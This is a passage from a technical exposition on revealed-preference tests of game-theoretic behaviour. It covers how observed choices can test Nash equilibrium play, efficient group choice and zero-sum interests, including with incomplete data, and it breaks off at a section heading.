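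A player who has committed to an action is much like a player whose action set contains only that action, so removing everyone except player 1 leaves something like player 1's one-player menu. Consistency resembles contraction in requiring a solution of the full game to remain a solution when some players are removed. If a profile solves all these smaller games, converse consistency requires it to solve the full game, much as expansion does. Peleg and Tijs also used variants of converse consistency to characterize strong Nash equilibrium and other solutions for players who can form groups. In Sprumont's setting, players who can form groups violate the corresponding condition, expansion, in the example with payoffs of 2, 0 and 1.

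Removing players, however, differs from removing actions. Ray (2000), in *Consistency, dummy and independence of irrelevant strategies for strategic games*, compared consistency with independence of irrelevant strategies, the counterpart of PC1 for solution concepts. Peleg and Tijs had shown that this condition implies consistency when combined with a "dummy" axiom, which deals with players who have only one strategy. Ray used an equilibrium concept for coalitions to show that consistency implies neither independence of irrelevant strategies nor the dummy axiom. Crescenzi shows that independence of irrelevant strategies alone does not imply consistency, using a rule that selects the Nash equilibria when the number of players is even and nothing when it is odd. An observer who watches a fixed group needs Sprumont's version, because removing actions leaves the number of players unchanged.

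### The same conditions with known preferences

Crescenzi posted his axiomatization of Nash equilibrium in December 2025 and revised it in November 2026. Like Peleg and Tijs, he studies solution concepts and takes preferences as known, but he makes games smaller by removing strategies. His independence of irrelevant strategies corresponds to PC1, and his merging consistency corresponds to persistence under expansion. He adds two axioms that connect solutions to preferences:

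- Joint dominance: if each player has a strategy that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, the combination of those strategies is a solution.
- Invariance to strictly dominated strategies: removing a strategy does not change the solutions if the player has another that is strictly better whatever the others do.

Crescenzi's proof is similar to that of Sprumont's theorem. Suppose a rule selects s although player j would gain by switching to another strategy t. Consider the smaller game in which player j has only t and their strategy in s, and everyone else has only their strategy in s. By independence of irrelevant strategies, s is still a solution. But t now strictly dominates player j's strategy in s, so removing that strategy should leave the solutions unchanged, which is impossible because s is no longer available. Every solution is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

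When all but one player are held at their strategies in a Nash equilibrium, the remaining player's equilibrium strategy is dominant in the resulting small game. Joint dominance therefore makes the equilibrium a solution to that game. The same is true for every player, and merging the small games shows that the equilibrium is a solution to the full game.

Crescenzi's list has no counterpart to PC2. He assumes that preferences are transitive, whereas Sprumont has to derive transitivity from the choices. Crescenzi also lets a rule select nothing, so games like matching pennies cause no difficulty. For expansion, he compares his merging axiom with a weaker one that Forgó proposed in 2015. Under Forgó's axiom, a joint action solves a game with at least three joint actions if it solves every smaller game containing it. With a complete domain, this axiom could replace expansion in Sprumont's theorem,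 because an equilibrium would pass from the two-cell menus to successively larger game forms, up to the whole table.

Because Sprumont starts from observed choices and Crescenzi from known preferences, their theorems can lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. A rule that selects every joint action in every game satisfies independence of irrelevant strategies, merging consistency and joint dominance, but Crescenzi rejects it because it also selects strictly dominated strategies. The rule passes Sprumont's full test because players who are indifferent between all outcomes would be willing to choose any action.

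The difference matters in an experiment with money. Suppose two people each get 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 dollars and the other gets nothing. Suppose also that each cooperates whenever that option is available, even when the other can only defect. This is one of the twelve records that pass Sprumont's test, and the players may care about each other's earnings. But if the experimenter treats the dollar amounts as the players' preferences, the same choices violate both axioms that Crescenzi adds, because cooperation is strictly dominated in dollars.

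## Telling equilibrium play from efficient group choice

Two people who cooperate in that experiment may be choosing separately, each out of concern for the other's earnings, or they may have agreed on a plan. Economists usually model agreement as efficient choice, in which the group picks only Pareto optima. An observer can test this theory with the same kind of data used to test equilibrium play.

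Sprumont calls a joint choice function f Pareto-rationalizable if each player can be assigned a single ranking such that f(B) is exactly the set of Pareto optima in every game form B. This includes game forms in which only player 1 can act. Even then, a group that decides together takes player 2's wishes into account, so the choice does not show what player 1 alone wants.

### Splitting one relation into several rankings

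Suppose nobody is ever indifferent, and say that x dominates y if everyone prefers x to y. The Pareto optima of a menu are the options that nothing else in the menu dominates. If a group picks x alone from {x, y}, then x dominates y. If it would accept either, its members disagree, but the choice doesn't show who prefers which.

Schenone's traveller, who picked Amsterdam over Brussels but would accept Korea as readily as either city, had intransitive preferences. A couple could make the same choices even if each partner had transitive preferences. Suppose one partner ranks Amsterdam first, then Brussels, then Korea, while the other ranks Korea first, then Amsterdam, then Brussels. Amsterdam dominates Brussels because both partners prefer it, but they disagree about whether Korea is better than either city. Offered all three, they would accept Amsterdam or Korea.

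Efficient choices can therefore violate beta, but they always satisfy alpha and gamma. An option that nothing dominates stays undominated when other options leave the menu, and an option that is undominated in each of two menus is also undominated in their union. Transitivity further implies that removing some of the rejected options never makes another rejected option acceptable, because at least one chosen option still dominates it.

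The difficult step is to divide the dominance relation into one ranking per person. Such a relation is a partial order, meaning it is transitive and has no cycles but may leave some pairs uncompared. Dushnik and Miller proved in 1941 that every partial order is the dominance relation of some group, as Demuynck (2011) explains in *The computational complexity of rationalizing Pareto optimal choice behavior*. The dimension of the partial order is the smallest number of people such a group can have.

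For example, a town council has six possible plans: a park, a pool or a library alone, or any two of them together. Every member prefers two facilities to either of them alone, and the members disagree about all other pairs of plans. So for each facility, some member must prefer it alone to the other two together. No member can have this preference for two different facilities. Someone who prefers the park to the pool and library together also prefers the park to the pool alone. They prefer the park and library together to the park, and therefore to the pool, so they can't also prefer the pool to the park and library. The same argument applies to any two facilities. The council therefore needs at least three members, and three are enough, so the relation has dimension 3.

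Assigning these views to people is a graph-colouring problem. Each view is a point, each colour stands for a member, and a line connects two points if nobody can hold both views. Connected points need different colours, so the three views need three colours. In *Implications of Pareto efficiency for two-agent (household) choice*, Echenique and Ivanov (2011) studied the case where an observer sees a two-person household's choices but not its members' preferences. They reduced the test for efficient choice to a graph-colouring problem, and showed that some preferences for the two members would make the observed choices efficient exactly when a certain system of quadratic equations has a solution. Quadratic equations can express a choice between two people because s² = 1 means that s is either 1 or −1, which can stand for the two members, and st = −1 requires s and t to stand for different members.

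When the data include a choice from every pair of options, Demuynck gives a test for two people that a computer can run quickly:

1. Let x dominate y whenever the group picks x alone from {x, y}.
2. Check that this relation is a partial order of dimension at most 2.
3. Check that the group's choices from each larger menu are exactly the options that nothing in the menu dominates.

For three or more people, the same approach involves an NP-complete problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every large case. An analyst who knows more about the preferences can check more conditions. Arlegi and Teschl (2022), in *Pareto rationalizability by two single-peaked preferences*, consider options on a line, such as tax rates, where each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Two such people must also reject options far from some central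 range.

Dimension doesn't matter in the two-by-two table, because two people are enough for any dominance relation on four cells. This follows from Hiraguchi's 1955 theorem that the dimension of a partial order on four or more options is at most half the number of options.

### Two players and one choice per game form

Sprumont proved that when two players choose one joint action from each game form, any record that is fully Nash-rationalizable is also Pareto-rationalizable, but the converse is false.

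The 64 records of the two-by-two table illustrate both parts. If the players choose a single cell from the whole table, efficiency requires that cell to dominate the other three, so it must also be chosen from both of its one-player menus. The diagonally opposite cell may be chosen from both, either one or neither of its own one-player menus. That gives four patterns for each of the four cells, so 16 records are Pareto-rationalizable. In three of the four patterns, the cell chosen from the whole table is the only equilibrium, and these are the 12 records that pass the full Nash test.

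The other four are the coordination records that fail the full Nash test only because the players never pick the second equilibrium. For instance, if they always pick (U, L), the record is efficient when both players rank (U, L) first and (D, R) second.

Sprumont's result does not extend to three players. Suppose Ann, Bea and Carl each decide whether to go to a party. Ann wants to go only if Carl goes and Bea doesn't, Bea only if Ann goes and Carl doesn't, and Carl only if Bea goes and Ann doesn't. Every game form has exactly one equilibrium, and when all three are free to choose, they all stay home. If they always play the equilibrium, their choices pass the full Nash test, but those choices can't be efficient group choices. To see why, start with Ann alone at the party and let only one person choose at each step. Bea joins, Ann leaves, Carl joins, Bea leaves, Ann joins and Carl leaves,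 so Ann is alone again. If these were efficient group choices, all three people would have to prefer each new situation to the one before it, which is impossible because the sequence ends where it began.

Passing the full Nash test never rules out that two players decided everything together. A record in which player 1 always chooses D and player 2 always chooses R could come from a prisoner's dilemma, but it also passes the Pareto test because both players might like (D, R) best. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) calls a solution concept discernible if an analyst can determine whether it generated the observed behaviour. With this kind of record, Nash equilibrium is not discernible from efficient choice.

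Evidence about each player's own preferences would help. *Empirical welfare economics* (2025) describes how a person's choices from several menus give an incomplete ranking, which an analyst can complete in different ways to see whether one outcome might dominate another. In the record above, efficiency requires both players to prefer (D, R) to (U, L), so the efficient explanation would fail if either player, choosing alone between the two, picked (U, L).

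The four coordination records are weak evidence of cooperation. They also pass the partial Nash test, so players who never talk to each other could have produced them by settling on one equilibrium. With any number of players, a record with one choice per game form that passes the full Pareto test also passes the partial Nash test, because the chosen joint action dominates every other one in its game form and no player gains by leaving it. In the two-by-two table, the two tests accept the same 16 records. In larger tables, the partial Nash test accepts more, including the record of the friends who switched from the station to the café when the museum closed. Their choices fail the Pareto test because they violate alpha.

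Some cooperation fails all of these tests. Suppose each player defects whenever the other has no choice, but they agree to cooperate when both can choose. Cooperation is then not an equilibrium, given their choices from one-player menus. It also fails the full Pareto test, because that test treats a lone player's decision to defect as a joint decision that benefits both. Each test assumes that one theory holds in every game form, but these players act separately in some and together in others.

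### Recording every acceptable choice

The comparison changes if the observer records all the joint actions the players would accept. The counts below cover both kinds of data for the two-by-two table.

| Result of the full tests | One choice per game form | All acceptable choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pass Nash and Pareto | 12 | 71 |
| Pass Nash only | 0 | 8 |
| Pass Pareto only | 4 | 40 |
| Fail both | 48 | 1,096 |

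In all eight records that pass only the Nash test, a chain of strict choices links two outcomes that are tied when compared directly. For example, suppose player 2 prefers L when player 1 plays U, and R when player 1 plays D. Player 1 prefers U when player 2 plays R, but is indifferent when player 2 plays L. The only equilibrium is (U, L). If the players were instead choosing efficiently as a group, both would have to prefer (U, L) to (U, R), (U, R) to (D, R), and (D, R) to (D, L). Both would then prefer (U, L) to (D, L), which contradicts their accepting either outcome when player 2 can only play L.

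The prisoner's dilemma gives one of the 40 records that pass only the Pareto test. Suppose the two people in the money experiment care only about their own earnings and choose together. In any one-player menu, switching actions helps one of them and hurts the other, so they would accept either outcome. From the whole table they would accept everything except mutual defection, since both earn more if both cooperate. Equilibrium play can't produce this record, because if each player is indifferent in every one-player menu, mutual defection is also an equilibrium and the players should accept it.

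These records can distinguish cooperation from equilibrium play, but they are hard to collect. Demuynck finds it difficult to imagine a real group that selects every Pareto optimum. People who bargain usually settle on one outcome, and which one depends on how they bargain.

Any record of choices by two or more people passes the partial Pareto test, which requires only that the observed choices be among the Pareto optima. Two of the people could have exactly opposite rankings, and then every option in every menu is Pareto optimal. Excluding ties therefore makes the partial Nash test informative but doesn't help with the partial Pareto test.

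Demuynck shows that the partial test can reject some records if the analyst knows in advance that everyone prefers certain options to others. One of his examples has the same structure as the town council. Suppose the analyst knows that every member prefers having two facilities to having only one of them. The council picks the park over the pool and library together, the pool over the park and library, and the library over the park and pool. Each choice is reasonable on its own because some member may care a great deal about one facility. But no member can favour two of these choices, so a council of two couldn't have made all three efficiently.

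### Choices that leave nobody below the status quo

Groups often choose whether to change an existing arrangement, and anyone who would lose from a change may be able to block it. In *Efficient and Non-Deteriorating Choice*, Bossert and Sprumont (2002) study group choice when an observer records both the available options and the status quo. Each chosen option must be efficient, and everyone must like it at least as much as the status quo. They use the partial standard with strict preferences.

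Without efficiency, the status quo requirement rules out only cycles. In the simplest cycle, from *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura 2007), the group moves from x to y when x is the status quo and from y to x when y is. Adding efficiency rules out more, even though efficiency alone rules out nothing. Suppose x, y and z are always available. The group moves to x when y is the status quo, so everyone prefers x to y. If the group chooses y when z is the status quo, that choice is inefficient because x was available.

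Bossert and Sprumont's condition, END-congruence, extends this reasoning to chains of choices. If the group chooses x when y is the status quo, everyone prefers x to y. If it also chooses y when z is the status quo, everyone prefers x to z. Under the condition, the group never chooses the last option in such a chain when the first is available. The condition is necessary for a group of any size n. For n ≥ 2, it is also sufficient when there are fewer than 2(n + 1) options in total, or up to five options for two people and seven for three.

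The town council example shows why the number of people matters. Suppose the council has only a park. If it were offered any two of the three facilities instead, it would accept the park with either the pool or the library. If it were offered only the pool and library together, it would keep the park. It makes the corresponding choices when it has only a pool or only a library. These choices satisfy END-congruence, but each refusal requires a member who prefers the single facility to the other two together. As before, no member can support two of the refusals, so two people couldn't have made these choices, but three could. For any finite set of options, a large enough group can explain every record that satisfies END-congruence.

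If every option is always available and only the status quo changes, the number of people no longer matters. The condition then requires the group to keep any option it ever chooses when that option is the status quo. Choices that satisfy this can be explained by supposing that everyone ranks the options the group ever chooses above all the others, and that two people rank the chosen options in opposite orders. Every move away from the status quo then benefits everyone, and no option dominates a chosen one. An experimenter who wants a simple test of joint decisions could therefore keep the menu fixed and change only the status quo.

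### Stable sets and the weak axiom

In cooperative game theory, smaller coalitions can also act together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed a solution for such games, now known as a stable set. An outcome x dominates y if some coalition can bring about x and all its members prefer x to y. A set of outcomes is stable if no outcome in the set dominates another in the set, and every outcome outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it.

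If a person's choices satisfy the weak axiom, the options chosen from each menu form a stable set. Here, x beats y if the person ever picked x and rejected y from the same menu. When two options are chosen from the same menu, neither can beat the other, since that would violate the axiom, and each rejected option loses to every chosen one. *On Game Solutions and Revealed Preference Theory* (Plott, 1974) credits *The finer structure of revealed preference* (Wilson, 1970) with relating stable sets to the strongest forms of rational choice, found in work by Richter and Hansson. For finite sets of options, Plott relates cooperative solutions to weaker conditions from his own work and from that of Richter and Sen.

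But a group that always chooses a stable set may violate the weak axiom, because dominance between coalitions need not be transitive. Suppose x dominates y and y dominates z, but no coalition can replace z with x. The only stable set in {x, y, z} is then {x, z}, because x dominates y, the only option that dominates z. Without x, the only stable set is {y}. The group therefore accepts z from the larger menu but rejects it from the smaller one, which violates alpha. So a violation of alpha shows that a group doesn't accept exactly the Pareto optima of each menu, but the group may still be cooperating by choosing a stable set.

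## Testing whether the players' interests are opposed

Two people who play an equilibrium may be rivals, partners or something in between. The difference affects whether an agreement could help them. In a pure conflict, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so every outcome is Pareto optimal and there is nothing to negotiate. Lee looked for a way to reject the claim that two people are in direct competition, even if their payoffs are unknown.

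In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero for every joint action. Choices reveal how players rank joint actions, not the size of their payoffs, so Lee uses an ordinal version in which player 2's ranking is the reverse of player 1's. A joint choice function f is rationalizable by a zero-sum game if there is a single ranking such that, for every game form B, f(B) is exactly the set of Nash equilibria when player 1 follows that ranking and player 2 follows its reverse.

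### Interchangeable choices

Interchangeability requires that if the players choose both (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) from a game form B, they also choose (a₁, b₂) and (b₁, a₂). Lee proved that, for two players and a complete domain, choices are rationalizable by a zero-sum game if and only if they satisfy interchangeability and Sprumont's two conditions, persistence under contraction and under expansion.

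The coordination record passes the full Nash test but fails this one, because the players choose (U, L) and (D, R) from the whole table but not (U, R) or (D, L). From one-player menus, player 1 picks (U, L) over (D, L) and (D, R) over (U, R), while player 2 picks (D, R) over (D, L) and (U, L) over (U, R). If their interests were opposed, player 2's choices would imply that player 1 prefers (D, L) to (D, R) and (U, R) to (U, L). Player 1 would then prefer (U, L) to (D, L), (D, L) to (D, R), (D, R) to (U, R), and (U, R) to (U, L), which is a cycle, so opposed rankings can't explain the record.

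To see that interchangeability is necessary, suppose that (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) are both equilibria of B in a zero-sum game. Write x ≽ y when player 1 ranks x at least as high as y. Player 2 then ranks y at least as high as x.

1. Player 1 doesn't gain by moving from (a₁, a₂) to (b₁, a₂), so (a₁, a₂) ≽ (b₁, a₂).
2. Player 2 doesn't gain by moving from (b₁, b₂) to (b₁, a₂), so (b₁, a₂) ≽ (b₁, b₂).
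3. Player 1 doesn't gain by moving from (b₁, b₂) to (a₁, b₂), so (b₁, b₂) ≽ (a₁, b₂).
4. Player 2 doesn't gain by moving from (a₁, a₂) to (a₁, b₂), so (a₁, b₂) ≽ (a₁, a₂).

The chain ends where it began, so both players are indifferent between all four cells. From (b₁, a₂), player 1 can only move within column a₂, where no cell is better for player 1 than (a₁, a₂), which ties with (b₁, a₂). Player 2 can only move within row b₁, where no cell is better for player 2 than (b₁, b₂), which also ties with (b₁, a₂). So (b₁, a₂) is an equilibrium, and the same argument applies to (a₁, b₂). Contraction and expansion are necessary because they hold for equilibrium play in any game.

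For the other direction, Lee combines the two players' choices into one relation, represented by arrows between cells. Within a column, an arrow runs from x to y if player 1 chooses x from {x, y}. Within a row, an arrow runs from x to y if player 2 chooses y from {x, y}. If the players' interests are opposed, player 1 ranks the cell at the end of each arrow no higher than the cell at its start. The main step is to show that no cycle contains a strict arrow, which is one where the player chooses only one of the two cells.

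The shortest cycle goes around four cells, a → b → c → d → a. Suppose the last arrow is strict and lies in a column, so player 1 chooses d and rejects a. Together, the arrows imply that the players choose b from both two-cell menus that contain it, and likewise d. By expansion, they choose b and d from the four cells together. Interchangeability means they also choose a, so by contraction player 1 must choose a from {a, d}, which contradicts the strict arrow. Lee rules out longer cycles by induction. Without cycles, the analyst can extend the arrows to a complete ranking. The extension adds comparisons only between cells that differ in both actions, so it doesn't change the equilibria.

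Transitivity matters more here than in the general Nash test. Lee constructed a three-by-three example that satisfies interchangeability and all of Sprumont's conditions except PC2, which makes each player's ranking transitive. In this example, the two players' combined choices form a strict cycle through six cells.

In *The graph structure of two-player games*, Biggar and Shames (2022) derive a similar test from known preferences. They consider only each player's preferences between outcomes that the player could switch between alone. They prove that these preferences fit a zero-sum game exactly when reversing one player's preferences leaves no cycle with a strict step. An analyst with a three-by-three table can therefore draw the preferences from the 18 two-cell menus as arrows, reverse one player's arrows, and look for such a cycle, instead of checking interchangeability in every game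 form.

### One record, two readings

If the record shows only one choice from each game form, interchangeability holds automatically. Lee's theorem then implies that any two players who pass the full Nash test on a complete domain could be in pure conflict. By Sprumont's result for two players, the same record is also consistent with efficient group choice. Combining the two theorems leads to the inference that an observer with such data can confirm equilibrium play and still be unable to tell whether the players are opposed or cooperating.

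Suppose two people each have a dollar, which they can keep or give up so that the other receives 3 dollars. If they care only about their own earnings, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping is worth one dollar more to each player whatever the other does. Keeping is worth the same extra dollar to the players in two other pairs, but in one pair each player loses a dollar when the other keeps, so their interests are opposed, and in the other pair each gains a dollar when the other keeps, so their interests are identical. All three pairs make the same choices in all nine game forms.

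*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) calls a game zero-sum equivalent if it is the sum of a zero-sum game and a non-strategic game, in which a player's action doesn't affect their own payoff. The prisoner's dilemma above is one such game. Biggar and Shames show more generally that a game without ties that fits both opposed and identical interests is dominance-solvable, meaning that repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves a single joint action. Every record that passes the full Nash test with one choice per game form comes from a game of this kind.

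### Observations that separate conflict from agreement

One way to distinguish opposed interests from efficient agreement is to record every joint action that the players would accept. Of the 79 such records that pass the full Nash test in the two-by-two table, 41 fit both, eight fit only opposed interests, and the 30 that violate interchangeability fit only efficient agreement.

Single choices can also rule out pure conflict under the partial standard. If the players in the coordination game pick only (U, L) from the whole table, they pass the partial Nash test, but their choices from one-player menus still form a cycle that cannot occur when interests are opposed. Of the 16 records that pass the partial Nash test, four rule out pure conflict in this way.

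Letting each player choose alone between two outcomes can rule out opposed interests as well as efficient agreement. In the dollar example, each person could choose privately between an outcome where both keep and one where both give, with a coin toss deciding whose choice counts. If neither is indifferent, two people with opposed interests will choose different outcomes, while two people in a prisoner's dilemma will both choose the one where both give.

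Information about payoffs can help too. Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett (2016), in *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations*, consider an observer who sees how often players choose each combination of actions in many slightly different versions of a game. The observer also knows either the players' average payoffs or how changes such as taxes shifted the payoffs. An optimization program then finds the zero-sum game that explains the data with the least variation between versions. In simulations of two firms deciding whether to enter a market, no zero-sum or nearly zero-sum game explained the behavior well. Without any payoff information, the method can't reject the hypothesis that the players' interests are opposed, because a game in which every payoff is zero fits all the data.

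### Players who care about relative earnings

Laboratory subjects may care more about earning more than their opponent than about how much they earn. Lee points out that if the game is symmetric in money, the differences in earnings form a symmetric zero-sum game, so the observer can test whether the subjects are playing that game or the original game in money.

Suppose two subjects can each join a shared project or work alone. They earn 4 dollars each if both join and 2 dollars each if both work alone. If only one joins, that person gets nothing and the other gets 3 dollars. If the subjects want to earn as much as possible, the game has two equilibria, one in which both join and one in which both work alone. A full record of their choices would include these two outcomes but not the ones where only one joins, which violates interchangeability. If they instead want to finish ahead of each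 other, working alone is always better. They would do so even when the other person can only join, giving up a dollar to finish 3 dollars ahead.

Subjects who always work alone pass the zero-sum test, but they might dislike shared projects. The experimenter knows the dollar amounts, so they can run a stricter test by checking whether the choices follow the particular ranking that relative earnings imply. If they do, that is better evidence of opposed interests than finding that some pair of opposed rankings fits.

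Like the general Nash test, the zero-sum test requires a pure-strategy equilibrium in every game form, so it can reject players whose interests really are opposed. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, prove that a symmetric two-player zero-sum game has a pure-strategy equilibrium unless it is a generalized version of rock-paper-scissors. But their result doesn't cover game forms in which the two players have different actions, and a complete domain includes those too.

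Biggar and Shames show that if two players have opposed interests and no ties, their game is either dominance-solvable or contains a two-by-two game form like matching pennies. Only the dominance-solvable games can pass the test on a complete domain, which is a severe restriction. A goalkeeper and a penalty taker would fail, although their interests are clearly opposed. Three-by-three games with no ties and no dominated actions have 156 distinct patterns of preference. Twenty-five of them fit opposed interests, and all 25 would fail the test. For such players, it is better to look for cycles in the choices from one-player menus and leave out the larger game forms.

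### Why interchangeability needs complete data

When some game forms are missing from the data, choices can satisfy interchangeability and the Nash test and still be inconsistent with a zero-sum game. In Lee's example, player 1 has the actions U, M and D, and player 2 has L, C and R. The observer sees two large game forms and all the one-player menus inside them. The players choose only (M, R) from {U, M} × {L, C, R}, and only (U, C) from {U, M, D} × {C, R}. The payoffs below, with player 1's listed first, produce these choices. The cell (D, L) is in neither game form.

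| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| D | not observed | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

Interchangeability holds because the players choose only one joint action from each large game form. But the two chosen actions, (U, C) and (M, R), are also both equilibria of {U, M} × {C, R}, which the observer never sees. If the players' interests were opposed, (U, R) and (M, C) would also be equilibria of that game form, but the choices from one-player menus rule this out. Checking the combined arrows for cycles would therefore show that the players' interests are not opposed, which the interchangeability test fails to detect.

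### How much structure choices can reveal

Barman and colleagues asked more broadly how complicated a game must be to explain the observed choices. They write the two players' payoffs as n-by-n matrices A and B and measure complexity by the rank of A + B. A non-zero matrix has rank one if each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The rank of any other non-zero matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. Zero-sum games have rank zero because every entry of A + B is zero.

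Their data need not include every game form and may include several choices from the same one. They look for the lowest-rank game that makes every observed choice a strict equilibrium.

If the players always have all n actions, a rank-one game can explain any data that some game can explain. Because the equilibria are strict, different observed choices never share a row or column, so the analyst can relabel them (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on. At (i, j), let player 1 get 2j² − (i − j)² and player 2 get 2i² − (i − j)². Neither player can change the first term of their own payoff, so each does best by matching the other. The payoffs add up to 4ij, which has rank one. A small adjustment removes any extra equilibria among actions never used.

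Barman and colleagues call a collection of game forms laminar if any two are either disjoint or nested. Suppose the observer sees one choice from each game form in such a collection, and the players keep choosing the same joint action in any smaller observed game form that contains it. Some zero-sum game then explains the data, with the observed choices as the only equilibria. The game forms in an experiment that only adds actions as it goes along are nested, so choices that are consistent in this way can't rule out a zero-sum game.

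Game forms that overlap without being nested can require a higher rank. To bound the rank, the analyst collects the choices from all such game forms and counts the rows and the columns they occupy. The crossing span is the smaller of the two counts. If the players meet the same consistency requirement and some game explains their choices, then a game of rank no higher than the crossing span also explains them.

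Barman and colleagues also show that some data can be explained only by games of high rank. They divide an n-by-n table into two-by-two blocks, and in each block the observer sees two strict equilibria, either both cells on the main diagonal or both on the other diagonal. Because the equilibria are strict, subtracting the players' combined payoffs on the other diagonal from those on the main diagonal gives a positive number in the first case and a negative number in the second. In a zero-sum game, this difference is always zero. They choose the equilibria so that the signs of the differences match a Hadamard matrix, a square array of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal. Any matrix with that pattern of signs has high rank, so the rank of any game that explains the data must grow at least in proportion to √n.

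Overlapping game forms make it possible to reject pure conflict, but they don't guarantee it. A complete domain has many overlaps, yet a zero-sum game explains every two-player record on it that passes the full Nash test with one choice per game form. Choices reject pure conflict only if the preferences they reveal are inconsistent when one player's are reversed and combined with the other's. Three observations can be enough: (U, L) chosen from the two-by-two table, (D, R) chosen from row D, and (D, R) chosen from column R.

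## Testing with missing observations

Sprumont's and Lee's theorems both assume a complete domain, but real data are usually far from complete. An analyst with fewer observations can still test for Nash equilibrium, but the difficulty of the test depends on which game forms are missing and whether the analyst uses the full or the partial standard.

### Extending congruence to several players

Richter's congruence axiom is a condition on one person's chains of comparisons, and Galambos adapted it to games. The notation s Wᵢ s′ means that player i reveals, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that joint action s is at least as good as s′. Each comparison must be between joint actions that differ only in player i's action, so in a two-player table each chain stays within a single row or column.

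Galambos's condition, I-Congruence, applies to every observed game form B. If every player reveals a preference for s over every other joint action in B that they could reach by changing only their own action, then the players must choose s from B. In symbols, if s Wᵢ (s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action s′ᵢ in Bᵢ, then s is in f(B), where (s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is s with player i's action replaced by s′ᵢ.

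I-Congruence is necessary for full rationalization no matter which game forms the observer has seen. Any preferences that explain the choices must agree with the revealed comparisons. A joint action that meets the condition is therefore an equilibrium, and the players should have chosen it.

Galambos proved that I-Congruence is also sufficient when the domain is closed. A domain is closed if, for every observed game form, the data also include all the one-player menus that result from fixing everyone else's actions and leaving one player with their whole action set. For a ten-by-ten table these are the ten rows and ten columns, so 21 game forms are enough instead of more than a million. (Single cells also belong to a closed domain, but nobody has a choice there.)

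The proof starts with the one-player menus, where I-Congruence reduces to Richter's axiom, so each player has a complete and transitive ranking that explains their choices. If the players choose s from B, each has revealed that s is at least as good as anything they could reach, so s is an equilibrium. Conversely, if s is an equilibrium of B, each player ranks s at the top of their one-player menu through s. The observer has seen that menu, and the player's ranking explains the choice from it, so the player chose s there. Every player has therefore revealed a preference for s over everything they could reach in B, and by I-Congruence s is in f(B). The argument fails if the menu is missing, because a player can rank s at the top without having revealed it.

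### Running the test on a closed domain

1. List the observed game forms and the choices from each, and check that the one-player menus inside every game form are there.
2. For each player, draw an arrow from every chosen joint action to each of the others in the same game form that this player could reach alone.
3. For each player, add an arrow from s to s′ wherever a path of that player's arrows leads from s to s′.
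4. In each game form, examine the joint actions that the players did not choose. The data fail if, from one of these, every player has arrows to all the alternatives they could reach alone. Otherwise the data pass.

The procedure takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data. Galambos allows up to n⁶ operations for the third step, where n counts the game forms and joint actions together. This bound is enough for his proof but much higher than necessary. Since a player's arrows never leave a row or column, the analyst can treat each row or column separately. A ten-by-ten table then needs about 20,000 operations with the textbook method.

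If we observe choices only from the whole table and from each of its rows and columns, the players pass the test if they choose a cell from the whole table exactly when they choose it from both its row and its column. Players who pick one cell at random from each of the 21 game forms would pass about one time in 244, so the test is demanding even with so few observations.

### Four choices that no preferences explain

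If the domain is not closed, data can satisfy I-Congruence but fail the full test. In Galambos's example, player 1 has the actions U and D, player 2 has L, M and R, and the observer sees four game forms.

| Open to player 1 | Open to player 2 | Chosen | Player 1 reveals | Player 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, D | L, M | (D, L) | (D, L) over (U, L) | (D, L) over (D, M) |
| U, D | M, R | (U, R) | (U, R) over (D, R) | (U, R) over (U, M) |
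| U | L, M | (U, M) | nothing | (U, M) over (U, L) |
| D | M, R | (D, M) | nothing | (D, M) over (D, R) |

The revealed rankings are consistent. Player 2 ranks L above M above R when player 1 plays D, and R above M above L when player 1 plays U. Player 1 prefers D against L and U against R. I-Congruence holds too, because there is no unchosen joint action that both players have revealed to be at least as good as their alternatives.

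However, no observed choice reveals how player 1 ranks (U, M) and (D, M). If player 1 ranks (U, M) at least as high as (D, M), then (U, M) is an equilibrium of the first game form, because player 1 has no reason to leave it and player 2 prefers it to (U, L). If player 1 ranks (D, M) at least as high as (U, M), then (D, M) is an equilibrium of the second game form, because player 1 has no reason to leave it and player 2 prefers it to (D, R). The players chose neither outcome in the game form where it would be an equilibrium. Since a complete ranking must fall under at least one of these cases, no preferences fit the observed choices.

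Closing this domain would require five more one-player menus, but adding {U, D} × {M} alone would expose the problem, because the data would violate I-Congruence whichever action player 1 chose from it.

The record does pass the partial test, because either ranking of (U, M) and (D, M) makes all four observed choices equilibria. The players left another equilibrium unchosen, but the partial test allows that.

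### What an unchosen joint action reveals

Under full rationalization, the analyst can infer from an unchosen joint action only that one player or another had a better action available. Each unchosen cell in a three-by-three table has four possible explanations, two for each player. In a ten-by-ten table, each has 18, and if the players choose only one cell, the analyst must satisfy 99 such either-or conditions at once.

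Other choices can rule out some of the explanations. In the four-form example, the players did not choose (U, M) from the first game form, so either player 1 preferred (D, M) or player 2 preferred (U, L). The third choice rules out that player 2 preferred (U, L), so player 1 must strictly prefer (D, M) to (U, M). In the same way, the second and fourth choices imply that player 1 strictly prefers (U, M) to (D, M), which is a contradiction.

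On a closed domain, the one-player menus resolve every "or" statement because they show which players would have stayed at each cell and which would have left. When menus are missing, the analyst may have to guess which explanation is right, work out what it implies for the rest of the data, and try another if it leads to a contradiction. Each extra guess can double the number of combinations.

### Why the general problem is hard

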